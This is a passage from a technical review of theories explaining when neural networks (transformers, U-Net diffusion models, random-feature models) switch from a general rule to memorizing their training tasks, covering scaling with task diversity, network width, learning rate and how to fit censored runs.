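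They worked out the eigenvalues for the case where H is much larger than n, and n much larger than D. About D of them are large and do not depend on n. They belong to the score of the whole distribution, so the time needed to generalize does not depend on n either. Another n eigenvalues, one for each training example, control memorization. At low noise, they lie between approximately

v²(√(H/n) − 1)² and v²(√(H/n) + 1)²

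where v depends on the noise level and on how the hidden units respond to their inputs. When H is much larger than n, both ends of this range are close to v²H/n. The learning time H/λ is then close to n/v², which is the linear law. The width cancels out, although in the U-Nets wider networks memorized sooner. The remaining eigenvalues belong to changes in the weights that affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

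The formula also implies that the scaling exponent changes as n approaches H. For the slowest memorizing component, the local exponent is 1/(1 − √(n/H)), which is 1.1 when n is 1% of H and 2 when it is 25%. For the fastest, it is 1/(1 + √(n/H)), which is 0.9 and 0.67 at the same two points. Measuring when memorization first appears would therefore give a flatter curve than measuring when it is almost complete. Bonnaire and colleagues define the memorization time by the slowest component.

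Above n = H, the network cannot memorize the training set however long it trains, because the set contains more numbers (Dn) than the second layer has weights (DH). Some overfitting remains, but the network no longer reproduces its examples. The capacity account applies above this limit and the spectral account below it. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a similar limit in U-Nets, at a point that depends on the network and the data. They did not measure it directly, but found the smallest n that avoids copying at one, three and eight times the training time needed for good images. This minimum rose with training time, and they expect it to approach the limit in very long runs.

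### A bound for other kernels

Favero and colleagues reached the linear law by a different argument, which covers any kernel that depends only on the distance between two inputs. When the noise level σ is low, the noisy versions of the training examples form n small, separate clouds. To memorize an example, the model has to learn a field that points inwards within one cloud and is absent elsewhere. They estimated the average eigenvalue of the components that make up this field and found that it is proportional to

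σ^ν / n

The factor 1/n appears because only a fraction 1/n of the training data falls in any one cloud. The factor σ^ν appears because the field points in opposite directions on opposite sides of the example, and a smooth kernel can hardly separate points so close together. The exponent ν depends on how smooth the kernel is at short distances. It is 2 for random features and 1 for a wide rectified linear unit (ReLU) network whose features barely change during training.

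The slowest part of the field must therefore take at least about n/σ^ν to learn. This bound does not determine when memorization begins, because the network could learn the faster parts sooner. But in simulations of a network with one hidden layer of 8,192 units, the onset itself scaled as n/σ. The dependence on noise is a more specific prediction than the linear dependence on n, which several mechanisms could produce, and it cannot be derived by counting the examples the network has to memorize.

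The same scaling appeared when Favero and colleagues initialized the network so that its features changed substantially during training, so the linear law probably does not depend on fixed features, at least in a network with one hidden layer. The size of the training steps may matter more. Both derivations assume infinitely small steps, and *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* finds that larger learning rates delay memorization in normalized training time, which neither derivation predicts.

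### The general rule as part of the memorizing one

Turnbull and Simon extend the spectral account from diffusion models to linear regression with K fixed tasks. In this setting, the components are polynomials in the numbers that make up a sequence, and a kernel machine learns the low-degree ones first.

The first useful component has degree one. It applies the average training task, w̄, to the final input and ignores the examples in the sequence. The next has degree three, because it multiplies the final input by the sum of the products yⱼxⱼ. This sum is the same crude estimate of the task that linear attention uses. Once the model has learned both components, its estimate for a sequence with true task w is on average

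ŵ ≈ w̄ + N/(N + D + 1) · (w − w̄)

provided that the training tasks vary equally in all directions. The estimate moves most of the way from the average task to the true one, whether or not the true task was in the training set. With D = 8 and N = 16 it moves 64% of the way, so it is a rougher rule than ridge regression. Components of degree five and above then pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

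The cumulants of the tasks explain why the higher degrees are specific to the training set. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. The third measures skewness, and the fourth measures kurtosis, or how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. The third cumulant first appears in full at degree five and the fourth at degree seven. In a normal distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero. Turnbull and Simon show that replacing the K training tasks with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance turns the memorizing predictor into ridge regression with that mean and covariance. In this sense, the general rule is the memorizing predictor without the higher cumulants.

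Kernel regression needs about N²D²/2 training sequences to learn the degree-three term. A sequence contains roughly ND numbers, which form about N²D²/2 products of two. None of these products helps with the task, but their eigenvalues are larger than the degree-three term's, so kernel regression has to fit them first. For D = 8 and N = 16, the formula gives about 8,200 sequences. SGD needs far more, because the formula assumes that all the data is fitted at once. In a random-feature network with D = 4, N = 5 and K = 8, the formula gives 200 sequences, but SGD took between 100,000 and a million to learn the general (degree-three) term. The error on new tasks began to rise again after about ten million sequences, as the network learned the degree-five term.

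Turnbull and Simon also trained a random-feature network on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen so that their mean was exactly zero and they varied equally in all directions. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of memorizing after nearly a billion sequences. The Bayesian account would also predict a long delay here, because the loss gap ΔL was tiny. Each sequence had 96 examples and little noise, so by a rough calculation ridge regression's squared error was only about 0.0016 above the unavoidable noise of 0.05, and memorizing could reduce it by no more than that. The result is therefore a weaker objection to explanations based on the size of the task list than it seems, even though four tasks take very little storage.

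### The same number of tasks with a later switch

Turnbull and Simon's experiment with transformers is a better test. They trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks, with D = 8, N = 16 and σ² = 0.25. Each set had a mean of exactly zero and the same covariance. The first consisted of ordinary random draws. For each of the other two, they took 128 tasks and added the negative of each one, which removes all the odd cumulants. They then adjusted the tasks numerically. After this, one set kept 30% of its original kurtosis and the other kept almost none.

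All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on the ordinary tasks then began to memorize, and those trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis did so later. Those trained on tasks without kurtosis still followed the general rule when training ended after 300,000 steps. According to the theory, they too would eventually memorize, using the remaining cumulants.

The number of tasks was the same in all three cases, so K cannot explain the differences. The length of the task list cannot explain them either. A symmetric set takes only about half as much information to store, since half of its tasks are negatives of the others. This should make memorization easier on the capacity account, and also on the Bayesian account if complexity is measured by the size of the list. The loss gap is also unlikely to explain the delay. The sets have the same covariance, so the average squared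 distance between two tasks is the same in each, and the memorizing predictor should be able to tell the tasks apart about equally well.

Comparing the two symmetric sets is the cleaner test of kurtosis, because they differ mainly in that respect. Memorization occurred late in one and did not occur during the run in the other. Comparing the ordinary and symmetric tasks does not isolate kurtosis, because the symmetric sets also lack skewness and the numerical adjustment reduced their sixth cumulant too.

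This result supports Turnbull and Simon's claim that K matters only because it affects how close the tasks are to a normal distribution. When tasks are random draws, each cumulant beyond the second is a sampling error that shrinks as K^(−1/2). A curve of t_x against K therefore mixes the effect of the number of tasks with the effect of their statistics. Two task sets of the same size can have quite different crossover times, and an exponent fitted to random sets need not apply to tasks chosen differently.

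K also affects how good the general rule is before any memorization. In random-feature networks with D = 8 that had learned only up to the degree-three term, training on up to four tasks left the error on new tasks close to the memorizing predictor's. With about 64 tasks, the error approached that of ridge regression. A small random sample of tasks has an unrepresentative mean and covariance, which distorts the general rule. Poor performance on new tasks at low K is therefore not enough to show that a network has memorized.

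The theory does not give a formula for t_x against K. In a kernel machine, smaller cumulants weaken the memorizing components without necessarily lowering their eigenvalues. In a network that learns its features, a weaker signal can also slow learning. In the simplest case, where the weights of two layers grow in proportion to each other, their growth rate is proportional to the strength of the signal. If the signal is a cumulant that shrinks as K^(−1/2), the delay before memorization starts would grow as K^0.5. This rough estimate is close to the K^0.47 that Raventós and colleagues fitted using an early marker, but it does not cover the later stages of the switch. One could test it by varying kurtosis at fixed K and checking whether the delay is inversely proportional to kurtosis.

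### How far the theory carries over

Fixed features make the theory solvable but distort its time scales. The random-feature network had not memorized four tasks after nearly a billion sequences, whereas Carroll and colleagues' transformers began to move away from the general rule after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but learning features evidently makes memorization much faster. Networks that learn features may still learn the components in the same order, even if the exponents change. In the transformer experiment, lower kurtosis delayed memorization as predicted, which supports this order, but the experiment tested only one value of K.

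Turnbull and Simon's theory also depends on normally distributed inputs and tasks. In the urn and Markov chain tasks, the distribution that produces the training tasks is not normal, so its higher cumulants are part of the general rule, and closeness to a normal distribution would be the wrong measure. It would be more natural to measure how closely the cumulants of the training tasks match those of the whole distribution, but nobody has shown that networks learn the general rule in these tasks by stopping at a low degree. Turnbull and Simon expect something similar to hold for in-context learning more widely, but do not claim to have shown it.

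Item-label classification fits the spectral account less well. In that task, copying already solves every training sequence, so the memorized labels are not a finer part of the same solution. Copying also fades, which Nguyen and Reddy attribute to weight decay, whereas a kernel machine keeps the broad components it has learned. In regression, the switch does not require weight decay, since Turnbull and Simon used none and their transformers still memorized the ordinary tasks. "Transience" may therefore refer to two different processes, losing a circuit in classification and adding fine detail in regression.

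The kinetic account also involves interactions that a kernel machine lacks. In a kernel machine, learning one component does not change how fast another is learned. In the experiments of Nguyen and Reddy and of Gibson and colleagues, memorizing early could prevent the general circuit from forming, and near the threshold the outcome varied from seed to seed. Independent components that decay at fixed rates would not produce this variation.

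Still, the spectral account could supply a theory of how memorization time grows with K, which Nguyen and Reddy had to measure because they had none. Its eigenvalues are rates of learning. The fast and slow components could then belong to separate circuits in some networks and to a single circuit in others. The reduced model of Gibson and colleagues shows that a single circuit can do both, since it memorizes and generalizes with the same circuit when it is wide enough.

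In regression, these cases cannot be distinguished from a network's outputs alone, because the memorizing predictor contains the degree-three term whichever part of the network computes it. Changing how fast one part learns would be more informative. Slowing the general component should leave the time needed to memorize unchanged if the components are independent, but shorten it if two circuits compete to reduce the same error.

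## Whether the curve against task diversity can tell the accounts apart

All four accounts allow the crossover time, t_x, to grow with the number of tasks, K, so the shape of the growth might distinguish them, but growth alone cannot. In the kinetic account, t_x follows memorization time, which can look like a power law, K^a, over a limited range. In the Bayesian account, the curve steepens as the loss gap ΔL shrinks, but t_x stays finite for every finite K. In the capacity account, t_x becomes infinite at a finite number of tasks, K_max. The spectral account does not yet have a formula for t_x as a function of K.

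### The curves side by side

On a log-log plot, the power law K^a has a constant slope of a, while the capacity form (K_max − K)^(−p) has a slope of pK/(K_max − K), which rises with K. The table compares two power laws with the capacity curve for p = 2 and K_max = 7,000, the values that Gibson and colleagues fitted for Markov chains. These are pure forms for illustration, and a real curve would probably mix them.

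| Curve | Slope at K = 700 | Slope at K = 3,500 | Slope at K = 6,300 | Growth from K = 100 to 700 | Growth from K = 3,500 to 6,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K^0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| K^1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 18.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| (7,000 − K)^(−2) | 0.22 | 2 | 18 | 1.2-fold | 25-fold |

The power laws can also represent the Bayesian account here, because ΔL hardly changes with K in the Markov chain task, so the Bayesian curve is nearly a power law with exponent β/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the exponents 0.7 and 1.5 correspond to β = 0.35 and β = 0.75.

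The capacity curve is the flattest of the three at low K and the steepest at high K, so steep growth over the first few hundred tasks is not evidence that a network is approaching a storage limit.

Adding a fixed number of steps to every crossover time, such as the time needed to learn the general rule, flattens all three curves, mostly at low K. If this offset equals each curve's own value at K = 100, growth from 100 to 700 tasks falls to 2.5-fold for K^0.7, 9.8-fold for K^1.5 and 1.1-fold for the capacity curve. Over that range, K^1.5 would look like K^1.2, and K^0.7 would look like K^0.46, which is close to the K^0.47 that Raventós and colleagues fitted for regression. From 3,500 to 6,300 tasks, the power laws grow almost as much as they would without the offset, and the capacity curve still grows 20-fold. The curves are easier to tell apart in this higher range because the differences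 between them are large and a fixed offset hardly changes them.

### Different curves can fit the same measurements

Gibson and colleagues' main runs used powers of two from 8 to 1,024 chains. Only four of these values, from 128 upwards, exceed the lower threshold of about 94, above which the network learns the general rule first. Between 128 and 1,024 chains, the pure capacity curve rises by 32% and stays within 2% of a straight line. Gibson and colleagues fitted the sum of a capacity curve and a linear term, which have almost the same shape over this range, so their contributions to the growth cannot be separated from measurements there. If the fit used only these four values, determining K_max, p, the size of the divergence and the linear term would leave no data to test the result.

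Gibson and colleagues also plotted the delays against K_max − K on logarithmic axes, next to a line with a slope of −2. K_max comes from the same fit, so this plot is not an independent check. Between 128 and 1,024 chains, K_max − K falls only from 6,872 to 5,976.

Runs with more chains would help distinguish the accounts, but they would need well over 1,024 chains. Suppose that ordinary growth in memorization time multiplies the capacity curve by K^0.7. The delay at 3,500 chains would then be 6.9 times as long as at 1,024, compared with 6.3 times as long if it grew as K^1.5. Normal variation between runs would hide that difference. The delay would be 27 times as long under the capacity curve and 11 times as long under K^1.5 at 5,000 chains, and 123 and 14 times as long at 6,000. A clear test therefore needs about 5,000 chains or more, and runs at least 27 times as long as those that show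 the switch at 1,024.

The urn task makes the Bayesian and capacity curves harder to distinguish, because ΔL shrinks noticeably as urns are added. With ΔL at about 9 − ln K nats per sequence, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the Bayesian crossover time is roughly proportional to

[K^0.3 / (9 − ln K)]²

A network that memorizes in a time proportional to K, but has a storage limit at 3,500 urns, might instead follow

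K / (3,500 − K)²

From 64 to 512 urns, the first curve rises 10.7-fold and the second 10.6-fold, and they agree to within about 1% at 128 and 256. At 2,048 urns, the crossover time would be 99 times as long as at 64 on the first curve and 179 times as long on the second. At 3,000, it would be about 240 and 2,200 times as long, respectively. (The formula for ΔL becomes less accurate at such high K, but it overestimates the Bayesian time.) Wurgaft and colleagues measured crossover times up to 512 urns. Faster-than-linear growth over this range fits their account, but it does not exclude a finite limit at a few thousand urns.

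### Runs that end before the switch

The crossover times that matter most are often missing because the runs were too short. Statisticians call such observations censored. If a run of a million steps ends without a switch, its exact t_x is unknown, but it is still useful to know that t_x is greater than a million.

In the regression measurements published by Carroll and colleagues, the slope depends heavily on how these runs are treated. On logarithmic axes, a straight line fitted to the step of lowest loss on new tasks against the number of training tasks has a slope of 0.99 for the nine runs with 16 to 256 tasks. Adding the runs with 362, 512 and 724 tasks lowers it to 0.83. With 1,024 or more tasks, the lowest loss came between step 138,000 and the end of training at step 150,000, so these networks had probably not begun to switch. Treating their recorded steps as crossover times anyway,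 up to 32,768 tasks, lowers the slope to 0.62.

Even the uncensored part does not follow a smooth curve. The slope is 0.24 from 16 to 46 tasks, 3.1 from 46 to 64, and 1.0 from 128 to 256.

Dropping the unfinished runs also biases the result. Suppose t_x really grows as K^1.5, with a median of 400,000 steps at K = 256 and 1.13 million at K = 512. At each K, five seeds switch at 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.4 and 2 times the median, and all runs stop after a million steps. All five seeds finish at K = 256, but only the two fastest finish at K = 512, and their median is about 680,000. Using only the finished runs gives an exponent of 0.76, about half the true value. If the other three are counted as switching after a million steps, the median of all five is also above a million, so the exponent must be at least 1.3.

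Near the lower threshold, where Nguyen and Reddy, as well as Gibson and colleagues, saw seeds split between two outcomes, some seeds go straight to memorizing and never learn the general rule. They have no switch to time, so t_x is undefined rather than late. Averaging over the other seeds is reasonable, but they are not a random sample, because their general circuit formed unusually early or their memorizing circuit was unusually slow. Gibson and colleagues found that the threshold varied between seeds, and aligned the seeds by their own thresholds before comparing them. A study of t_x should start far enough above the threshold that nearly every seed generalizes, or report the share that did.

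Points can also be missing at low K, where the crossover may come before the earliest time at which Wurgaft and colleagues apply their formula. The comparison then leaves out the earliest crossovers, so it tests the formula over a narrower range.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives an example in which the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. This shows that the number of tasks changes the outcome, but two values are not enough to distinguish the accounts, because a power law, a Bayesian curve and a capacity curve could all produce the same contrast.

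### Learning rates and definitions

Measuring time by the sum of the learning rates instead of in steps doubles the exponent for Carroll and colleagues, because their learning rate was rising. It halves the exponent for the long urn runs of Wurgaft and colleagues, because their learning rate fell as t^(−1/2), so the sum grows as t^(1/2). Growth as K^1.5 in steps would become K^0.75, which is slower than linear instead of faster.

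Neither way of measuring time is clearly correct. The sum of the learning rates is a natural measure if training follows a smooth path down the loss surface, but the noise in training also depends on the learning rate. It would be safer to repeat the measurements with two learning-rate schedules and check which conclusions hold under both.

The definition of t_x can also change the exponent, even within one account. In the Bayesian example with 100 urns, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the memorizing predictor's share reaches 10% at 0.46 t_x and 90% at 1.74 t_x. At 1,000 urns, the complexity gap ΔC is about three times as large and the switch is sharper, so these points move to 0.80 t_x and 1.22 t_x. If the midpoint grows in proportion to K, the 10% point has an exponent of 1.24 and the 90% point has one of 0.85.

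The early marker has the larger exponent in this example, so the choice of marker would not explain why Raventós and colleagues found a smaller exponent than Wurgaft and colleagues did.

Two definitions can disagree about whether a switch has started. In the regression runs of Wurgaft and colleagues with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance rose towards memorizing while the distance from ridge regression was still falling. This counts as a slow switch in progress if the switch is defined by relative distance, but not if the network must first move away from ridge regression.

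### Predicting the runs that were left out

A fairer comparison would fit every curve to the same runs at low K and then use it to predict runs at higher K. A flexible formula can fit the low range for the wrong reasons, as the two urn curves do, but it is much less likely to predict the high range by accident. Researchers would have to state how many free parameters each curve has and, before looking at the high-K results, choose the marker, the learning-rate schedule and the range of K.

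Unfinished runs can enter the fit through a standard method from survival analysis. For each curve, one assumes a spread of crossover times between seeds, with probability density f(t | K), and calculates

log-likelihood = Σ log f(tᵢ | Kᵢ) + Σ log P(t_x > Tⱼ | Kⱼ)

The first sum covers runs that switched at time tᵢ, and the second covers runs that had not switched when training ended at time Tⱼ. A curve scores worse if it predicts that a run in the second sum should already have switched. The capacity curve incurs no penalty for runs above K_max that had not switched, but a single clear switch there would refute it, at least for that value of K_max.

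A run that ends without a crossover is most informative when one curve predicts a crossover within the run and the other predicts a later one. In the urn example, the Bayesian curve predicts that the crossover at 3,000 urns takes about 240 times as long as at 64 urns, while the capacity curve predicts about 2,200 times as long. If a run at 3,000 urns lasted 500 times the crossover time at 64 urns and ended without a crossover, that would be evidence against that Bayesian curve.

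The comparison also needs several independent sets of tasks at each K. Gibson and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues, and Carroll and colleagues all build their larger sets by adding tasks to the smaller ones. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of adding tasks, but any peculiarity of the first few tasks carries over to every larger set. Gibson and colleagues also used the same chains for all four seeds behind each delay. The spread between these seeds shows how much t_x varies with initialization and training noise, but not how much it would vary with different chains.

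### What one exponent can decide

Adding tasks changes several things at once. The network has more to store, memorization usually takes longer, ΔL shrinks, the memorizing predictor becomes more complex, and the tasks represent their source more closely. If c₁, c₂ and so on stand for these causes, the local slope is

d log t_x / d log K = Σᵢ (∂ log t_x / ∂ log cᵢ) · (d log cᵢ / d log K)

The first factor in each term is the effect of a cause on t_x, and the second is how much that cause changes with K. A measured exponent gives only the sum of the terms, so a strong effect of one cause can produce the same exponent as weaker effects of several others.

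An exponent can still rule out particular versions of an account. If someone measured α and β separately, a slope that stayed above (β + 1)/(1 − α) at very high K would contradict the Bayesian formula. A slope that stayed below 1 as K kept growing would contradict any account in which the network must memorize a fixed share of the tasks before it switches. Neither result would show which of the remaining accounts is right.

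Changing one cause at a fixed K measures its effect directly, and can distinguish causes even if the original curves against K look alike. Suppose a change to the network doubles K_max from 7,000 to 14,000 without changing the speed of memorization at low K. If t_x is proportional to (1 − K/K_max)^(−2), it falls by only 10% at 700 chains but by a factor of about 30 at 6,300. Making the memorizing circuit learn twice as fast should instead roughly halve t_x at both values, provided that memorization takes up most of the delay.

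Existing experiments of this kind cover only part of the problem. Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of individual circuits, but measured the effect on the lower threshold rather than on t_x. Turnbull and Simon delayed the switch by changing the statistics of the tasks, but only at K = 256.

Interventions also have side effects. Shorter input sequences, for instance, change ΔL, but they affect how quickly the general circuit forms and how well the network can identify a task too. The results of an intervention are convincing only if the researchers check which of these quantities it changed.

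### How each account could answer

Supporters of the kinetic account can reply that it predicts t_x will follow the time the memorizing circuit needs, without specifying a fixed exponent. A very steep curve would not refute this, since Song and Ye found that the time to memorize random labels grows exponentially as a network nears its capacity. Testing the reply would require measuring the memorizing circuit's speed at each K, including how much the general circuit slows it down, and predicting t_x from those measurements without fitting it.

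The best defence of the Bayesian account is that the same three parameters have to fit how t_x changes with K, how gradual each switch is, and what the network outputs along the way. A rival account that matches only the crossover times explains less. The formula fails mainly on the late switches with 256 and 512 urns, and a second learning-rate schedule could test whether the learning rate caused them.

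A storage limit is unlikely to explain those late switches, even though a network close to its limit would also memorize more slowly than expected. An urn with eight types of ball has seven free probabilities, so 512 urns require 3,584 numbers, while the network's MLP has about 33,000 weights. The partial memorization that Gibson and colleagues found above about 256 Markov chains is better evidence for the capacity account, because it does not depend on the shape of the delay curve or on the fitted value of K_max.

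On the spectral account, K may be the wrong variable for the horizontal axis, because it is only a proxy for the statistics of the tasks. One could test this by drawing many sets of 256 tasks, measuring how much each set's statistics differ from those of the source, and checking whether networks trained on the sets that differ most switch strategies first.

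## What network width does to the crossover time

Several accounts fit the measurements of how the crossover time t_x varies with the number of tasks K. Varying another quantity helps to distinguish them, and the easiest to vary is the width H, the number of units or channels in a layer. Under every account, wider networks can switch to memorizing earlier, though for different reasons.

### What each account predicts

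On the kinetic account, width can change how fast each circuit learns, and t_x roughly halves if memorization becomes twice as fast. The lower threshold, the number of tasks at which the general rule first appears, depends on the relative speed of the two circuits. It stays the same if both become twice as fast, but Nguyen and Reddy's K^0.7 law implies that it rises 2.7-fold if only memorization does.

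The spectral account does not posit separate circuits that width could speed up. If width multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, the network learns both the broad features and the fine detail sooner, and the ratio between their learning times does not change.

In the Bayesian formula, width can lower β, the exponent on complexity. In the earlier example with 100 urns and α = 0.5, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 shrinks the complexity gap ΔC from 6.9 to 1.8, which makes the switch happen 15 times earlier. With 1,000 urns, the same change makes it 19 times earlier, so the curve of t_x against K becomes flatter as well as lower.

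On the capacity account, width raises K_max, the number of tasks beyond which memorizing is no longer worthwhile. The switch to memorizing then happens only slightly earlier at low K but much earlier near the old limit. Doubling the width of every layer about quadruples the number of weights. If that raises K_max from 7,000 to 28,000 Markov chains, the wider network will switch when trained on 10,000 chains, while the narrower one never would.

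An earlier switch at a single K fits all of these. The predictions differ in what else changes.

| Account | When the general rule appears | Threshold in the amount of data | Curve of t_x against K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic, both circuits equally faster | Earlier | Lower threshold unchanged | Lower, same slope |
| Kinetic, only memorization faster | Same time | Lower threshold rises | Lower, same slope |
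| Spectral, all components equally faster | Earlier | Unchanged | Lower, same slope |
| Bayesian, smaller β | Outside the formula | Boundary at a given step moves to higher K | Lower and flatter |
| Capacity, larger K_max | Same time | Upper threshold rises | Lower mainly at high K |

### Diffusion models of three widths

Bonnaire and colleagues trained face-generating U-Nets with a width H of 16, 32 or 64 base channels, which gave about 1, 4 and 16 million weights. Wider networks produced good images sooner and also began to copy training images sooner, with both times proportional to 1/H. Good images appeared after about 3,000,000/H steps, which is 190,000 steps for the narrowest network and 47,000 for the widest. At 32 channels, copying began after 300 steps per training image, which scales to 600 at 16 channels and 150 at 64.

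The two times therefore coincide at a little over 300 images, whatever the width. With 1,024 images, all three networks take 3.3 times as long to start copying as to start producing good images. The spectral account predicts this if extra width speeds up all components equally, and the kinetic account predicts it if extra width speeds up both circuits equally. If extra width had mainly helped memorization, the widest network would have needed more images before it had any period of generalization.

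Bonnaire and colleagues say that establishing the full dependence on model size would take many more than three widths. They also trained small residual networks with 64, 128 and 256 units on data from two overlapping bell curves. Memorization time again fell as 1/H, but the results for generalization time were inconclusive, so only the U-Nets provide evidence that both times fall equally.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar. At widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, the wider models memorized much earlier and had a shorter period of generalization. The period would also shorten if width made generalization and memorization begin earlier by the same factor. In the U-Nets trained on 1,024 images, it shrinks from about 430,000 steps to 110,000 because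 both times fall fourfold. Only a change in the ratio of the two times would show that the speed-up is unequal.

### Fewer steps but more compute

Wider networks reach the switch in fewer steps, but each step takes more compute. Two connected layers of width H have H² weights between them, so the compute per step grows roughly as H². If the number of steps falls as 1/H, the total compute needed to reach the switch grows as H. Going from 16 to 64 channels cuts the steps to a quarter and multiplies the compute per step by about 16, so the widest U-Net begins to copy after about four times as much compute as the 16-channel one.

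For a fixed amount of compute, wider networks copy less. Training the narrowest U-Net for 2.4 million steps is just enough for it to start copying from a set of 4,000 images. The same compute trains the widest one for 150,000 steps, which is enough to start copying from a set of only 1,000.

The effect on total compute depends on which layers grow. If only a transformer's MLP becomes wider, compute per step grows at most in proportion to H, so total compute stays about the same or falls if the number of steps falls as 1/H. If every layer becomes wider and the number of steps does not fall, total compute grows as H².

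### Width or learning rate

The 1/H law might say more about the learning rate than about width. Consider an output that is a sum over H hidden units:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)

If the output is wrong by an amount e, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each aᵢ by ηeφᵢ(x). The output then changes by

ηe Σᵢ φᵢ(x)²

which grows in proportion to H because there are H terms in the sum. At a fixed learning rate, a network twice as wide corrects its errors twice as fast, and the number of steps to reach any given point falls as 1/H. The largest learning rate at which training remains stable also falls as 1/H, because larger corrections eventually overshoot. The best learning rate therefore tends to fall with width, and using one rate for all widths gives the wider networks larger effective steps.

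Bonnaire and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 at every width. Their random-feature theory divides the sum above by √H, which removes this effect. In that theory, the width cancels out of both times when H is much larger than n. The difference in scaling could explain why the U-Nets follow a 1/H law that the theory does not predict. One could test this by lowering the learning rate from 0.01 at 16 channels to 0.0025 at 64. If the explanation is right, all three U-Nets should then take about the same number of steps.

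The theory does leave a smaller effect of width near the capacity limit at n = H. At low noise, the time to learn the slowest memorizing component is proportional to

n / (1 − √(n/H))²

Raising H from 4n to 16n shortens this time by a factor of 2.25, but raising it again to 64n shortens it by a factor of only 1.36. Under a 1/H law, each step would shorten it fourfold. For the fastest memorizing component, the minus sign becomes a plus, and raising H from 4n to 16n makes the time 1.44 times longer. A wider network could therefore reach an early marker of memorization later and a late marker sooner.

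The ratio between the two times in the U-Nets is more trustworthy than either time alone, because a speed-up common to both cancels out. It is not completely safe, though, because larger learning rates can delay memorization in normalized training time. The larger effective steps in wide U-Nets may therefore have delayed memorization and hidden a real advantage that width gives it.

The usual remedy is the maximal-update parametrization (µP), which sets the initial weights and learning rates so that the size of the updates does not depend on width. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) explains that, in theory, the best learning rate then stays constant, so one can tune it on a small network and reuse it on larger ones. The paper reports that µP was effective for scaling up its networks, but that there was a clear instability when the learning rate was reused on very large ones.

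Attri and Guth used µP in their study of memorized photographs. Wurgaft and colleagues instead kept the learning rate at 0.0005 for every width in their main runs. Nguyen and colleagues kept it at 0.001 when they compared transformers of different sizes, and their largest transformers failed to converge at that rate.

### Width and the number of tasks together

Wurgaft and colleagues varied width and K in the same experiment. They gave their transformers MLPs with 32, 256 or 512 units and kept the rest of the network at a width of 64. Wider networks memorized more, with the boundary between generalizing and memorizing moving to higher K. When the researchers fitted the Bayesian formula to each version, β fell exponentially with the width of the MLP. They suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less.

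With only three widths, it is hard to tell an exponential from other falling curves. Extrapolating the exponential also gives an odd result, because if β fell to zero, the two predictors would have equal prior probability, ΔC would vanish, and a very wide network would favour memorizing from the start. The exponential may describe this range of widths but not much wider networks.

The boundary could also move for reasons other than a change in β. Widening only the MLP probably speeds up memorization more than the attention layers, especially at a fixed learning rate, so the kinetic account predicts a shift in the same direction. Storage could matter too. At seven numbers per urn and one number per weight, the narrowest MLP, with 4,096 weights, has room for about 585 urns, and the widest has room for more than 9,000. The experiment went up to 4,096 urns. The Bayesian formula has no storage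 limit, so a fit might represent one as a heavier penalty on complexity.

The formula at least gives different predictions for a lower β and a uniform speed-up. Learning s times as fast multiplies its parameter γ by s^(1−α), which shifts t_x by the same factor at every K and does not change β. The shift in t_x would be a weak way to tell them apart, since 15-fold and 19-fold are not very different, but the course of each switch is more informative. In the example with 100 urns, the memorizing share reaches 90% at 1.7 t_x when β = 0.3, but only at 5.0 t_x when β = 0.2. A wider network with a lower β should therefore switch earlier but more slowly relative to t_x. After a uniform speed-up, the curves should coincide once time is divided by t_x.

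Carroll and colleagues found a much smaller effect in regression. They trained four transformers: their main model with a width of 512, one with a width of 256, and two with a width of 128. They widened the embeddings and MLPs together. All four developed very similarly across the range of K, and the threshold beyond which networks stayed near ridge regression rose only slightly with size.

Increasing the width from 128 to 512 gives roughly 16 times as many weights, so if storage limited the threshold in proportion to the number of weights, the threshold should have risen a lot. Storage is an unlikely limit here anyway, because 256 tasks in eight dimensions take only 2,048 numbers. A fourfold speed-up should also have raised the threshold, because the networks could have completed later switches within the same run. The threshold would double if t_x grows as K² and quadruple if t_x grows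 in proportion to K. It rose only slightly, which suggests either that these networks did not speed up nearly as much as the U-Nets or that t_x climbs very steeply near the threshold.

### How width affects memorization itself

Experiments on data with no general rule show more directly how size affects memorization. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number and width of the attention heads in transformers that memorized random bit strings. Larger transformers memorized a string of a given rank in fewer steps. The power-law exponent relating a string's rank to the number of presentations it needed was −0.7 with twelve layers and −0.85 with one, regardless of the number and width of the heads. Larger transformers followed the power law up to higher ranks before it levelled off.

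In these experiments, size changed the speed of memorization and the range over which the law held, but not the law's slope. If memorization behaved the same way after a general rule had formed, the plot of t_x against K would shift down and stay straight over a longer range as width increased. That would fit the kinetic and capacity accounts combined better than it would fit a falling β, which flattens the curve. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the total amount memorized grew in proportion to the number of weights, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, which supports the assumption that storage grows as H² when every layer widens.

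Adding weights helps only in the parts of a network that have too few. In the one-layer transformers of Nguyen and colleagues, performance fell sharply when the MLP was narrower than the vectors it received from the attention layer, but widening it beyond that brought little improvement. They attribute the faster learning of larger networks to attention passing more information to the MLP. Likewise, a larger averaged task vector raised K_max in the reduced model of Gibson and colleagues. In the sweep by Wurgaft and colleagues, the narrowest MLP was half as wide as its input and the other two were four and eight times as wide. Removing this bottleneck could account for much of the difference between the two narrowest MLPs.

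Attri and Guth ran the experiment closest to the one needed to answer the crossover question. They combined eight widths, spanning a factor of 128, with five dataset sizes and set the learning rates by µP. The width needed to memorize n photographs with random labels grew as about n^0.4, and the width needed for random pixels grew as n^0.5 to n^0.7. If storage capacity were the only limit and grew as the square of the width, the exponent would be 0.5.

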